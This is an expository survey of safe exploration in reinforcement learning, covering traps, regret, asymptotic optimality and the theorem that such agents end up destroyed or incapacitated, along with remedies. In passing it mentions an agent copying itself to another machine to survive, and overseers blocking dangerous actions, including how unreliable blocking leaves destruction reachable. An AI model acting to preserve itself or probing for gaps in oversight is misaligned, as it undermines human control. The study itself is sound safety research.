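# Learning agents that avoid irreversible mistakes through caution, interruption and help from a mentor

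## Markov decision processes, traps and two standards of success

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by acting. At each step the agent takes an action, its surroundings respond, and it receives a number called the reward. At first the agent has no information about what its actions do, so it has to try them, which is called exploration. Exploration does little harm in a video game or a simulator, where a bad move loses only one round, but elsewhere a bad move can be irreversible. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car, which cannot make up for a crash by driving superbly later.

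Safe exploration is the study of how an agent can learn without making irreversible mistakes. Researchers have tried restricting the agent to places it can return from, having it plan for the worst case consistent with its evidence, letting a person interrupt or block it, and letting a more knowledgeable mentor choose for it. They state most of these proposals, and the results on their limits, using a model called the Markov decision process.

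### States, actions and value

*Faster Fixed-Point Methods for Multichain MDPs* (Zurek and Chen, 2025) defines a Markov decision process (MDP) in the standard way, as a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a transition function and a reward function. The transition function $P(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability that the next state is $s'$ when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. The reward function $r(s,a)$ gives the reward for that action, here a number between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. A policy $\pi$ assigns to each state an action or a probability distribution over actions. A learning agent does not know the transition function of its MDP.

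To compare policies one needs a single number for a whole future of rewards. The usual choice is the discounted value,

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots \,\right],$$

where the agent starts in $s$ and follows $\pi$, $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. A reward that comes one step later counts for $\gamma$ times as much.

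Suppose a robot stands on a ridge, where every step earns 0.5. It can also descend into a valley. The descent earns 1, but the slope is too steep to climb back up, and each later step in the valley earns 0.2. With $\gamma = 0.9$, staying on the ridge forever is worth 0.5 + 0.45 + 0.405 + … = 5, while descending is worth 1 + 0.18 + 0.162 + … = 2.8, so the robot should stay. With $\gamma = 0.5$ the two values are 1 and 1.2, so it should descend. The preference flips at $\gamma = 0.625$. Even an agent that knows everything about its environment may therefore choose to enter a place it can never leave, if it discounts the future heavily enough. Some theorists avoid this by dropping the discount and ranking policies by their gain, the average reward per step in the long run. By that measure the ridge is worth 0.5 and the valley 0.2, and the one-off reward for the descent has no effect.

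### Traps, and why theorists usually assume a way back

An MDP is communicating if the agent can get from every state to every other state under some policy. *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (Yu and Heidt, 2026) explains that in such an MDP the agent can always undo a mistake by steering back out. The general class, without this restriction, is called multichain MDPs. These may contain what Zurek and Chen call "inescapable regions" of states, and the best reward available may differ between regions. Yu and Heidt give the example of a robot that descends a slope it cannot climb. They hold that essentially any real system with effectively irrevocable decisions is a multichain problem.

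A trap is a set of states that the agent cannot leave once it has entered, usually one with low reward. The valley is a trap. Not every irreversible action leads to a trap, since an agent may leave a state for good and lose nothing by it. Zurek and Chen give a precise test for the harmful irreversible actions. Let $\rho^*(s)$ be the best gain that any policy can reach from state $s$. An action is "gain-dropping" if the expected value of $\rho^*$ after the action is lower than it was before. Descending from the ridge is gain-dropping because it takes $\rho^*$ from 0.5 to 0.2. They show that every gain-dropping action carries some chance of reaching a state from which no policy is sure to return. If there were always a sure way back, the agent could take it and then do as well as before. In a communicating MDP, $\rho^*$ is the same in every state, so no action is gain-dropping.

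Many papers use "ergodic" for what is defined above as "communicating". Stricter authors reserve "ergodic" or "recurrent" for a much narrower class, in which the agent keeps visiting every state whatever policy it follows. *Deterministic MDPs with Adversarial Rewards and Bandit Feedback* (2012) explains that the stricter condition applies to "every" policy, while the weaker one requires only "some" policy. The weaker condition, communicating, is the one that matters for irreversible mistakes.

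Most of the theory of reinforcement learning concerns agents that can recover from mistakes. Plaut and colleagues explain that the algorithms behind the usual guarantees in effect try all possible behaviours, so a proof that this works needs a limit on the loss from any one trial. A communicating MDP provides that limit because the agent can always return to earlier states. A periodic reset also provides one by returning the agent to a starting state after a fixed number of steps, as when one game ends and another begins.

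*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) cites a lower bound on the reward that a learner must forgo over $T$ steps in the worst case. For an MDP with $S$ states and $A$ actions, the bound is proportional to $\sqrt{DSAT}$. $D$ is the diameter, the expected number of steps between the two states that are farthest apart when the agent takes the quickest route. If the MDP has a trap, the agent cannot get from some states to others, so $D$ is infinite and a guarantee stated in terms of $D$ no longer limits how much reward the learner may forgo.

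Simplifying assumptions are common in theoretical work and often do little damage. For example, an algorithm designed for noise with a bell-shaped distribution usually does only slightly worse on real noise. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) argue that the assumption of a world without traps is an exception. An algorithm designed under that assumption may fail catastrophically in a world that has traps, because its designers didn't account for catastrophe.

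### Heaven or Hell

Plaut and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a three-state problem. The agent begins in a state with two actions. One leads to Heaven, where reward is high forever, and the other to Hell, where it is low forever. The agent cannot tell from what it observes beforehand which action is which.

An older form of the problem, due to Marcus Hutter, appears in Jan Leike's thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016). In one environment the first action leads to heaven and the second to hell, and in another the actions are swapped. Any fixed choice is perfect in one environment and as bad as possible in the other. Choosing at random does not help much. An agent that takes the first action with probability $p$ ends up in hell with probability $1 - p$ in one environment and $p$ in the other, so its chance of hell is at least a half in at least one of them.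 More computing power or a better algorithm would not help, because the agent gets its first informative observation only after it has made the only choice that affects the outcome.

The problem becomes trivial if the agent can recover from a wrong choice. If Hell had an exit to the start state, an agent that chose wrongly could leave, take the other action and lose only a few steps out of an unlimited future. If the agent were reset every hundred steps, it would waste at most one round of a hundred steps. Without an exit or resets, the agent faces a dilemma described by Plaut and colleagues. It cannot neglect an untried action, because the action could lead to paradise, and it cannot risk the action, because it could lead to disaster. They address this by letting the agent ask a mentor.

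### Regret and asymptotic optimality

Has an agent that walks into Hell failed? The answer depends on the standard of success, and the literature has two.

The first is regret. Take a reference policy, which may be the best possible policy or that of a mentor, start it in the same state as the agent, and let the two run separately for $T$ steps. Regret is the difference in the total reward they can expect:

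$$\text{Regret}(T) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r^{\text{ref}}_t\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\right].$$

The rewards $r^{\text{ref}}_t$ are those that the reference policy collects in the states it reaches itself. A learner does well by this standard if its regret is sublinear, meaning that regret divided by $T$ goes to zero as $T$ grows. Suppose that each step in Heaven gives a reward of 1, each step in Hell gives 0, and the first step gives the same reward either way. An agent in Hell then gets 1 less than a mentor in Heaven on every step but the first, so its regret is $T - 1$, which is nearly the maximum.

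The other standard, asymptotic optimality, comes from Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*. It concerns only the future, judged from wherever the agent now is. Write $h_{<t}$ for the history, meaning everything the agent has done and observed before step $t$, and $\mu$ for the true environment. The value of a policy after that history is

$$V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_{<t}) = \frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\, \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty} \gamma_k r_k \,\middle|\, h_{<t}\right], \qquad \Gamma_t = \sum_{k=t}^{\infty} \gamma_k.$$

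Here $\gamma_k$ is the weight on the reward at step $k$, in the ordinary case $\gamma^k$. Dividing by $\Gamma_t$ keeps values between 0 and 1, so that the ridge in the earlier example is worth 0.5 instead of 5. Without this division every value would shrink to zero as time passed, and all policies would look equally good in the limit. Let $V^*_{\mu}(h_{<t})$ be the highest value that any policy can reach after the same history. A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in a class of environments if, for every $\mu$ in the class,

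$$\lim_{t \to \infty} \left[ V^*_{\mu}(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_{<t}) \right] = 0 \quad \text{with probability 1.}$$

It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the same holds for the average of the shortfall over time:

$$\lim_{t \to \infty} \frac{1}{t} \sum_{k=1}^{t} \left[ V^*_{\mu}(h_{<k}) - V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_{<k}) \right] = 0 \quad \text{with probability 1.}$$

Lattimore and Hutter wrote their definitions for environments without chance; the clause about probability, which Cohen and colleagues include, extends them to the rest.

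Both terms in the brackets depend on the agent's actual history. Once the agent is in Hell, the best available policy also earns 0, so the shortfall is 0. If the agent takes the wrong action at the first step and $\gamma = 0.9$, the two standards differ as follows.

| Step $T$ | Regret over $T$ steps | Shortfall in future value at step $T$ | Average shortfall up to step $T$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
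| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 9 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 99 | 0 | 0.009 |

The agent meets both the strong and the weak standard. Any policy is asymptotically optimal in this problem, because the agent's actions after the first step make no difference. Lattimore and Hutter recognised this consequence when they proposed the definition, and thought it unavoidable when learning in environments with traps. Cohen and colleagues remark that an agent in a trap is "(finally) acting optimally". Asymptotic optimality is therefore poor evidence that an agent is safe. As Leike and colleagues point out, it gives the agent no incentive to avoid traps.

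An agent can also have low regret but fail the strong standard. Leike and colleagues describe a choice between two levers, one that always pays 1 and one that always pays 0, and an agent that pulls the bad lever only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. In a thousand steps it pulls that lever ten times, for a regret of 10. But at each of those steps its future value falls short of the best by at least $1 - \gamma$, or 0.1 when $\gamma = 0.9$, and it never stops making these pulls. The agent is therefore weakly asymptotically optimal but not strongly so.

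The two standards are connected when an agent can recover from its mistakes. Leike and colleagues imagine an agent that behaves as badly as it can for $t - 1$ steps and then switches to the optimal policy, and compare its prospects with those of an agent that followed the optimal policy from the start. They call an environment recoverable if the difference vanishes as $t$ grows. They prove that in a recoverable environment, under mild conditions on the discounting, an agent has sublinear regret if its expected shortfall goes to zero. Without recoverability, even the optimal discounted policy can have linear regret. For example, the robot with $\gamma = 0.5$ knows its environment perfectly, but it descends at once and collects 20.8 in a hundred steps, against 50 for a robot that stays on the ridge.

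### General environments and Bayesian agents

A finite MDP is a restrictive model because it lets an agent learn about a state by returning to it. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, give the example of a chatbot. The person it talks to never returns to the same state during a conversation, so the chatbot cannot simply count what happened the last time. Some theorists therefore work with general environments, in which the probabilities of the next observation and reward may depend on the entire history. Cohen, Catt and Hutter's 2020 paper gives an example that no finite set of states can capture, in which the reward is 1 if the agent correctly labels the number of the current step "prime" or "composite", and 0 otherwise.

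The only restriction they keep is that some computer program can calculate the probabilities. Lattimore and Hutter justify it by the hypothesis that the physical universe is computable, perhaps with some randomness added. Cohen and colleagues also had a safety reason for looking beyond finite MDPs. They wanted to know whether the danger of exploration would fade as agents became more advanced, as one might hope if it arose only in finite MDPs.

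It is not obvious that any agent can be asymptotically optimal in so large a class. The environment may change after the agent has stopped exploring, so the agent must explore forever, and in stretches long enough to detect changes whose effects appear slowly. Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic policy can do this and still meet the strong standard, even when the environments are deterministic, but a randomised policy can. An agent that explores with probability $1/t$ at step $t$ explores infinitely often, although the probability goes to zero. The 2019 paper used that idea to construct the first agent known to be strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, provided that it does not become more and more farsighted. A year later the same three authors proved that, under one assumption, any agent with such a guarantee ends up either destroyed or unable to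 be destroyed.

Several of these agents are Bayesian. A Bayesian agent begins with a prior, a list of environments it considers possible with a probability $w(\nu)$ for each environment $\nu$. After a history $h$ it updates them by Bayes' rule,

$$w(\nu \mid h) = w(\nu)\, \frac{\nu(h)}{\xi(h)}, \qquad \xi(h) = \sum_{\nu} w(\nu)\, \nu(h),$$

where $\nu(h)$ is the probability that $\nu$ would have produced the observations and rewards in $h$, given the agent's actions. Environments that predicted well gain weight. In the simplest design the agent then picks the action with the highest expected value under the updated probabilities. In Heaven or Hell, an agent whose prior gives 0.7 to the environment where the first action leads to Heaven will take that action. If the other environment is the true one, a single observation moves all the weight onto it, and the agent then knows for certain where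 Heaven was.

AIXI, which Hutter introduced in 2000, is the Bayesian agent whose prior covers every computable environment and gives more weight to those that shorter programs can generate. *AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) describes AIXI as a model of a maximally intelligent agent, but also notes Laurent Orseau's proof that it explores too little to be asymptotically optimal.

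## Why an agent that must become optimal ends up destroyed or incapacitated

An asymptotically optimal agent must eventually do as well as possible from its current position in every computable environment, including those that change their behaviour after a million steps. Although an agent stuck in a trap meets this standard, it is very demanding in other respects. Leike and colleagues remarked in 2016 that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore every trap, because any trap might contain "hidden treasure". A 2020 theorem by Cohen and colleagues formalises this idea. If a strongly asymptotically optimal agent keeps getting opportunities to destroy itself, then with probability 1 it eventually does so. If the opportunities run out instead, Cohen and colleagues call the agent incapacitated.

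### Events, contexts and access

An event $E$ is the set of infinite histories in which a certain thing happens. "The agent gets destroyed" is an event, and so is "the agent receives a reward of 1 at least a thousand times". A context $C$ is a set of finite histories that describes a situation, such as "the agent is standing at the edge of a cliff". The contexts in the theorem are decidable, meaning a computer program can determine whether any given history belongs to the context.

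Cohen and colleagues deliberately leave "destroyed" undefined. It could mean that all later rewards are 0, or that the agent's actions no longer affect what it observes. Both definitions can go wrong. For example, an agent might start a copy of itself on another machine before the original stops receiving reward, and some people would say that it had survived. The proof only requires that some set of histories counts as destruction. For sceptics who doubt that such a set exists, Cohen and colleagues construct one. They model the sceptic's brain as a probability distribution over answers, and include every history for which that brain would say, with probability above 0.9, that the agent seems to have been destroyed.

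An event is accessible infinitely often if the agent never runs out of recognisable chances to bring it about. Formally, there must be a computable deterministic policy $\sigma$, a decidable context $\tau$ that occurs infinitely often, a number of steps $k$ and a probability $\varepsilon > 0$ such that

$$P^{\sigma}_{\mu}\left(h_{<t+k} \in E \mid h_{<t}\right) \geq \varepsilon \quad \text{whenever } h_{<t} \in \tau.$$

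Here $\mu$ is the true environment, and $h_{<t+k} \in E$ means that $E$ has happened before time step $t+k$, whatever comes later. In the cliff example, $\tau$ is standing at the edge, $\sigma$ is stepping forward, $k$ is 1 and $\varepsilon$ is the chance that the fall is fatal. If no combination of policy, context, horizon and probability meets the condition, the event "becomes inaccessible".

The theorem rests on one assumption about the true environment, which the authors call No Heaven. Whatever the agent does, its value must not approach the maximum:

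$$\limsup_{t \to \infty} V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_{<t}) < 1 \quad \text{with probability 1.}$$

The agent may still receive the top reward of 1 infinitely often, but it cannot receive close to that for nearly all of its effective horizon, the stretch of future steps that carries almost all of the discounted weight. With $\gamma = 0.9$, for instance, the next 44 steps carry 99% of the weight.

Under this assumption, Cohen and colleagues prove that if the agent's policy is strongly asymptotically optimal, then for every event $E$, with probability 1, $E$ either happens or becomes inaccessible.

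### The proof

For example, an agent might have two actions. Walking gives a reward of 0.5 per step, and pressing a button gives 0. The agent has already pressed the button $n - 1$ times. A hypothetical environment $\nu_n$ is identical to the true one until the $n$th press, and from that press onwards it gives a reward of 1 at every step.

The agent's observations have the same probability in $\nu_n$ as in $\mu$ until it presses again. If it never does, it keeps earning 0.5 a step in $\nu_n$, where the best policy, pressing, is worth 1. It then falls short by 0.5 at every later step, so it is not asymptotically optimal in $\nu_n$. But the agent is assumed to become optimal in every computable environment, and $\nu_n$ is computable because a program can simulate $\mu$ and count the presses. The agent must therefore press an $n$th time. This holds for every $n$, so the agent presses infinitely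 often.

The No Heaven Assumption guarantees that walking gives a reward of less than 1 per step. If walking already gave a reward of 1 per step, the agent could do no better in $\nu_n$ and could leave the button alone.

Most dangerous behaviours take more than one step, so the full proof needs an induction. Let $\sigma$ be any computable deterministic policy, $C$ any decidable context that occurs infinitely often, and $m$ any number of steps. A run is a stretch of $m$ steps in which the agent follows $\sigma$, starting from $C$. The environment $\nu_{m,n}$ copies $\mu$ until the agent has completed $n$ runs, and then gives reward 1 at every step. A history is "poised" if the agent has completed $n - 1$ runs and is one step short of completing the $n$th. In a poised history, taking that step is worth 1 in $\nu_{m,n}$.

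1. For any $m$ and $n$, poised histories occur only finitely often. Suppose instead that they occurred infinitely often. The agent would then never have completed the $n$th run, since after that no history would be poised. So $\nu_{m,n}$ would have behaved exactly like $\mu$ all along, and the agent's value would have stayed below 1 by some margin. The best available value in each poised history is 1. The agent would fall short by that margin infinitely often, which strong optimality forbids.
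2. For one-step runs, every occurrence of $C$ after $n - 1$ runs is poised. If the agent stopped at $n - 1$ runs, poised histories would occur infinitely often, because $C$ does. So it never stops.
3. For longer runs, assume that the agent follows $\sigma$ from $C$ for $m - 1$ steps infinitely often. If it stopped at $n - 1$ complete runs, each later stretch of $m - 1$ steps would end in a poised history, and there would again be infinitely many of them. So it never stops completing runs of $m$ steps either.

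According to the Try Everything Lemma, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent follows every computable policy, for every number of steps, infinitely often from every decidable context that keeps recurring.

The theorem now has a short proof. If destruction is accessible infinitely often, there is a policy that destroys the agent with probability at least $\varepsilon$ whenever the agent follows it for $k$ steps from $\tau$. By the lemma, the agent follows this policy for $k$ steps infinitely often, and we can choose infinitely many of these attempts that do not overlap. The probability of surviving the first $N$ of them is at most $(1 - \varepsilon)^N$, which goes to zero as $N$ grows. If each attempt carries a 1% risk, the agent has about a 37% chance of surviving 100 attempts and about a 0.7% chance of surviving 500.

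The only fact about destruction that the proof uses is that the agent could cause it. The same conclusion therefore applies to any other event the agent could cause, such as injuring a bystander or wiping its own memory.

Lattimore and Hutter proved in 2011 that no deterministic policy can be strongly asymptotically optimal, also by inventing an environment that looks the same to the agent but rewards what it has neglected. In their example, "up" gives a reward of 0.5 and "down" gives 0. A strongly optimal policy must eventually stop playing long stretches of "down", because they keep lowering its value. Lattimore and Hutter then construct an environment where a long enough stretch of "down" unlocks a reward of 1 forever. The policy never finds this reward, and falls short of the optimal value by at least a quarter. A randomised policy can avoid this failure by making its long stretches of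 "down" rarer and rarer but never stopping them entirely. Cohen and colleagues work out what an agent that succeeds in this way must have done.

### The version for weakly optimal agents

A weakly optimal agent only has to be optimal on average over time, so it can neglect opportunities that come up rarely enough. Cohen and colleagues therefore restrict their second theorem to contexts that occur "regularly", meaning on some positive fraction of steps in the long run. According to the theorem, any event either happens or stops being regularly accessible. For example, a cliff edge that the agent reaches every tenth step is regular, but one that it reaches only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on is not. The agent may never go over the second edge, because a shortfall at so few steps has no effect on the long-run average.

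The button argument proves this for one-step dangers. The proof for longer dangers, in the paper's appendix, has a gap. It shows that poised histories cannot occur regularly, but this does not imply the stated conclusion that they occur only finitely often.

A counterexample shows that the gap matters. Let $\gamma = 0.5$, and suppose that walking gives a reward of 0.9, a press gives 0, and two presses in a row destroy the agent. If two presses instead led to Heaven, with a reward of 1 from the second press on, pressing twice would still be worth only 0.5 to an agent that had not yet started, so the agent should keep walking. Once it had made the first press, the second would be worth making, but the agent can make single presses so rare that it loses nothing on average by skipping the second. It can therefore survive and still be weakly optimal, although it could destroy itself at any time,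 if it tests single presses forever and never presses twice unless it observes something unexpected.

The theorem does hold for dangers close enough to matter to the agent. With ordinary discounting, the button argument works for a danger the agent can reach in $k$ steps whenever $\gamma^{k-1}$ is greater than the value the agent already obtains. If $\gamma = 0.99$ and that value is 0.5, this covers any danger within 69 steps. The theorem for strongly optimal agents does not need this restriction, because strong optimality rules out any shortfall that keeps recurring, however rare.

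### How Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq explore

Cohen and colleagues discuss three Bayesian agents with guarantees in general environments. The agents differ in how they decide when to explore.

Thompson sampling goes back to a 1933 proposal by William Thompson. Leike and colleagues adapted it to general environments as follows:

1. Draw one environment at random, according to the current probabilities.
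2. Follow the policy that would be optimal if that environment were the true one, for one effective horizon.
3. Update the probabilities and draw again.

The effective horizon at step $t$ is the smallest $k$ for which $\Gamma_{t+k}/\Gamma_t$ falls below a tolerance $\varepsilon_t$. This tolerance shrinks towards zero over time, so the agent commits to each draw for longer and longer.

This agent keeps pressing the button. The environments $\mu$ and $\nu_n$ assign the same probability to everything that has happened so far, so Bayes' rule keeps the ratio of their weights the same as in the prior. The weight of the true environment, $\mu$, does not go to zero, so neither does the weight of $\nu_n$. Eventually the agent draws $\nu_n$ and presses the button. If nothing happens, that rules out $\nu_n$ but not $\nu_{n+1}$. The presses become rarer because the prior assigns less weight to each later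 environment, but they never stop.

Leike and colleagues illustrate how much exploration this can involve with a slot machine that has 101 levers. The first pays 0.95, one of the other hundred pays 1, and the rest pay 0. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent that maximises expected reward pulls the first lever forever, because it would expect to lose far more reward by searching than it would gain from the extra 0.05. An agent using Thompson sampling instead guesses which lever pays 1, pulls it, and guesses again if it was wrong, so it tries about fifty levers on average before it finds the right one. If one of the other levers were lethal, this agent would run a large risk for a very small gain.

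Sources disagree about which guarantee Thompson sampling has. Leike and colleagues proved that its expected shortfall goes to zero, but left open whether it is weakly asymptotically optimal. Cohen and colleagues list it as weakly asymptotically optimal. The button argument applies to either guarantee, because a shortfall that recurs on a fixed fraction of steps also keeps the expected shortfall from going to zero.

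BayesExp, which Lattimore and Hutter introduced, explores in order to gain information. When the agent observes a new stretch of history $h'$ after a history $h$, the information gain measures how much its probabilities have changed:

$$\text{IG}(h' \mid h) = \sum_{\nu} w(\nu \mid hh') \log \frac{w(\nu \mid hh')}{w(\nu \mid h)}.$$

The agent in Heaven or Hell might assign a probability of 0.7 to the first action leading to Heaven. Either action would reveal which one leads to Heaven, for an expected information gain of 0.88 bits. An agent that cared only about information would therefore be indifferent between them, although one leads to Hell.

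In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, the BayesExp agent calculates at each decision point the largest expected information gain that any policy could achieve over the effective horizon. If this exceeds a threshold $\varepsilon_t$, which falls towards zero, the agent follows the most informative policy for the whole effective horizon. Otherwise it takes one step of the policy with the highest expected reward. Because the prior has finite entropy, there is only a finite amount of information to gain, and exploration takes up a shrinking share of the agent's time.

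Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, is the strongly optimal agent from Cohen and colleagues' 2019 paper. It considers "expeditions" of every length. An $m$-step expedition is the plan for the next $m$ steps with the largest expected information gain. At any moment the agent may start a new expedition or continue one that began $k$ steps ago, and it takes the corresponding action with probability

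$$\rho_{m,k} = \min\left\{ \frac{1}{m^2(m+1)},\; \eta\, V^{\text{IG}}_{m,k} \right\},$$

where $V^{\text{IG}}_{m,k}$ is the expected information gain of the expedition and $\eta$ is a constant. The first term keeps the probabilities from adding up to more than 1. With the remaining probability, Inq maximises expected reward.

Inq must choose an expedition again at every step to finish it, so long expeditions are rare. The probability of choosing a three-step expedition is capped at 1/36 per step, so the chance of choosing it three times in a row is at most about 1 in 47,000. This inefficiency is deliberate, because if Inq committed itself to long expeditions, its value would drop sharply each time it set out, and it would not be strongly optimal.

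BayesExp and Inq return to the button for the same reason. As long as $\nu_n$ keeps some weight, another press would be informative. If the agent stopped pressing, the information available from a press would stay above some fixed amount while other sources of information were exhausted. BayesExp's threshold would eventually fall below that amount, and Inq's probability of exploring would not converge to zero. Cohen and colleagues note that all three agents satisfy the Try Everything Lemma even where the No Heaven Assumption fails.

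None of the three exploration rules accounts for harm. BayesExp and Inq choose explorations only for the information they provide, and an action that might destroy the agent can be very informative. Thompson sampling accounts for reward, but only in the environment it has drawn. If that environment has treasure at the bottom of the cliff, the agent jumps, even if nearly all the other environments on its list have rocks there.

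### A Bayesian agent that stops exploring

An agent that simply maximises its expected reward under its current probabilities behaves differently. It explores when the information is likely to be worth the cost, and at some point it may stop. Cohen and colleagues work through an example with two actions and $\gamma = 0.9$. Action 0 always pays 0.5. Action 1 pays 0 before some unknown step $i$ and 1 from step $i$ on. The agent gives a probability of 1/2 to the possibility that action 1 never pays, and a probability of $\frac{1}{2(i+1)(i+2)}$ to each step $i = 0, 1, 2, \dots$

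At step 0 there is a probability of 1/4 that action 1 pays already. If the agent tries it once, and goes back to action 0 if it fails, its expected value is

$$0.25 \times 1 + 0.75 \times 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.5875,$$

compared with 0.5 for never trying. So it should explore.

Now suppose the agent tries action 1 at step 100 and gets 0. This rules out every $i$ up to 100, and the probability that action 1 never pays rises to 102/103. Even if action 1 were certain to pay at the next attempt in all the remaining cases, another try would be worth at most

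$$\tfrac{102}{103} \times 0.45 + \tfrac{1}{103} \times 1 \approx 0.455,$$

which is less than the 0.5 from action 0. The agent gives up on action 1. By the same calculation, a failure at any step from 9 onwards would be enough to make further attempts a bad bet.

If action 1 starts giving reward at step 200, the agent will never find out, and will get half the reward it could have forever after. Laurent Orseau called this the "good enough effect". *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* restates Orseau's general result that for every Bayes-optimal agent, there is a computable environment in which the agent's value eventually stays exactly one half below the best possible. AIXI is Bayes-optimal, so the theorem about destruction does not apply to it.

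Orseau's result came before the destruction theorem and at first looked like a defect of AIXI. Lattimore and Hutter called it "somewhat surprising", since people had assumed that Bayesian agents have a principled way to balance exploring with using what they know. They suggested repairing AIXI by adding exploration. Given the later theorem, Cohen and colleagues think it reasonable for AIXI to decide that more exploration is not worth the risk.

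A Bayes-optimal agent can still be unsafe. Its caution depends entirely on its prior, and Leike and colleagues point out that a sufficiently bad prior can make it follow almost any bad policy. It also explores before it is sure. In the example, it tries action 1 at odds of one in four, and it would do the same if the expected loss included a modest chance of destruction.

### How much the theorem shows

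In the theorem, "incapacitated" is a technical term for an agent whose destruction has become inaccessible. Cohen and colleagues concede that the word doesn't fit a chess program, which never had a way to destroy itself. They defend it for advanced agents in the real world, where nearly any useful ability could also be used for self-destruction. They give the example of mental hospitals, where even a pen is known to give people this capacity.

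The defence is plausible for an agent that has lost the use of its arms, but less so for one that has become safer. A robot might grow sturdier with experience, so that it is certain to survive its first fall and its $t$th fall is fatal with probability $1/t^2$ for $t \geq 2$. Even if it falls infinitely many times, it has an even chance of surviving them all. But the risk per fall eventually drops below any fixed $\varepsilon$, so by the definition its destruction is inaccessible and the robot is incapacitated, even though it can still do everything it could do before. An agent in a world with nothing lethal in it is also incapacitated, from the first step. The theorem gives reason for alarm only where an agent cannot remove the dangers around it without losing much of its ability to act.

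The theorem also gives no bound on when the agent will be destroyed, because asymptotic optimality doesn't limit how slowly an agent may explore. An agent that pressed the button with probability $1/t$ at step $t$ would press it infinitely often, but it would need about $10^{217}$ steps to reach 500 presses on average. In small worlds, destruction can happen quickly. When Cohen and colleagues ran Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq on a ten-by-ten grid in which each cell had a one-in-five chance of holding a trap, the agents explored until they fell into one.

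The theorem is also limited to agents that are guaranteed to become optimal in every computable environment. The paper describes its results as applying to any agent that acts, observes the payoff and cannot rule out any computable environment in advance. That description is too broad, since AIXI fits it and may stop exploring. Deep reinforcement learning systems have no guarantee of becoming optimal, so the theorem does not show that they will destroy themselves. It does show that nobody should try to give them that guarantee by making them explore more thoroughly.

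Ruling out environments like $\nu_n$ helps only if it lets the agent learn about a danger without trying it. It seems odd for an agent to keep pressing a button that has done nothing 499 times because the 500th press might lead to paradise. If the designer knows that the button always works the same way, the agent can stop after a few presses. But an agent can still die the first time it tries something dangerous.

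Cohen and colleagues treat it as already known that agents built for low regret fall into traps. They think their result is significant because asymptotic optimality is a much weaker goal than low regret, yet it still leads to destruction. They conclude that researchers in safe exploration need to decide what they are trying to achieve, because the familiar goals are unsuitable. One of them recalls wondering as a child whether he might be able to fly if he jumped from high enough up. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he could not settle the question and might be missing out on something enormous.

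The paper's closing discussion compares the agent's situation to childhood. Parents try to arrange a child's surroundings so that most mistakes are reversible, accepting the risk of a broken arm but not of a broken neck. By the time they stop supervising, the child should know enough to judge which unknowns are too dangerous to investigate.

### Premises that a remedy could give up

The most direct remedy is to give up the guarantee of optimality. An agent that only has to match some benchmark can leave an action untried even if that action might lead to paradise. Cohen and colleagues do this with an agent called Mentee, which lets a mentor explore for it and aims to do at least as well as the mentor. An agent that plans for the worst plausible case also gives up optimality, because it will pass over opportunities it cannot distinguish from dangers.

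A designer can instead give up the claim that the agent can handle every computable environment. If nearby states are known to behave alike, the agent can use the slopes it has already climbed to learn that another is too steep. The guarantee then holds only in environments where nearby states do behave alike.

Another option is to keep the guarantee and cut off access to destruction, for example by having an overseer block dangerous actions. The theorem still applies, but harmlessly, because the agent can't reach destruction. The overseer has to be extremely reliable, though. Suppose an action it should block is always fatal, and it misses one attempt in a thousand. Destruction is then still accessible, with $\varepsilon = 0.001$, and an agent that keeps trying has a 0.7% chance of surviving 5,000 attempts.

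The last premise, the No Heaven Assumption, depends on the reward scale as well as on the world. A designer could make this assumption false by giving the maximum reward for safe behaviour, so that no other environment could yield more. The agent would also have to be built to recognise this and stop exploring, and Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq are not. Cohen and colleagues point out that stopping exploration in this way would amount to freezing the agent's policy, after which it would learn nothing more.

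## Exploring only where the agent can return or has evidence of safety

An agent without an overseer can still protect itself by skipping some of the exploration that asymptotic optimality requires. It can avoid any action it may be unable to undo, or wait until what it has learned nearby shows that the action is safe. Human beginners often do both. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) describes a novice who flies a model helicopter low enough that it would land safely with the motor off, and skiers who stay out of valleys that have no lift.

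### A way back with a set probability

Almost any move in a physical system carries some small chance of disaster, so an agent that insisted on a certain way back could hardly move. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore let the user choose a safety level $\delta$, such as 0.98. The agent has a belief $b$, a probability distribution over the transition functions $P$ that its MDP might have. It leaves a home state $s_0$ under an exploration policy $\pi_o$, and at a random time $T$ someone recalls it. The exploration policy is $\delta$-safe if there is a return policy $\pi_r$ for which

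$$\mathbb{E}_{P \sim b}\; \mathbb{E}^{P}_{\pi_o}\left[\, \Pr\nolimits^{P}_{\pi_r}\left(\text{the agent reaches } s_0 \text{ from } S_T\right) \right] \geq \delta,$$

where $S_T$ is the agent's state when the recall comes. In a communicating MDP that the agent knows completely, every policy passes this test at every level.

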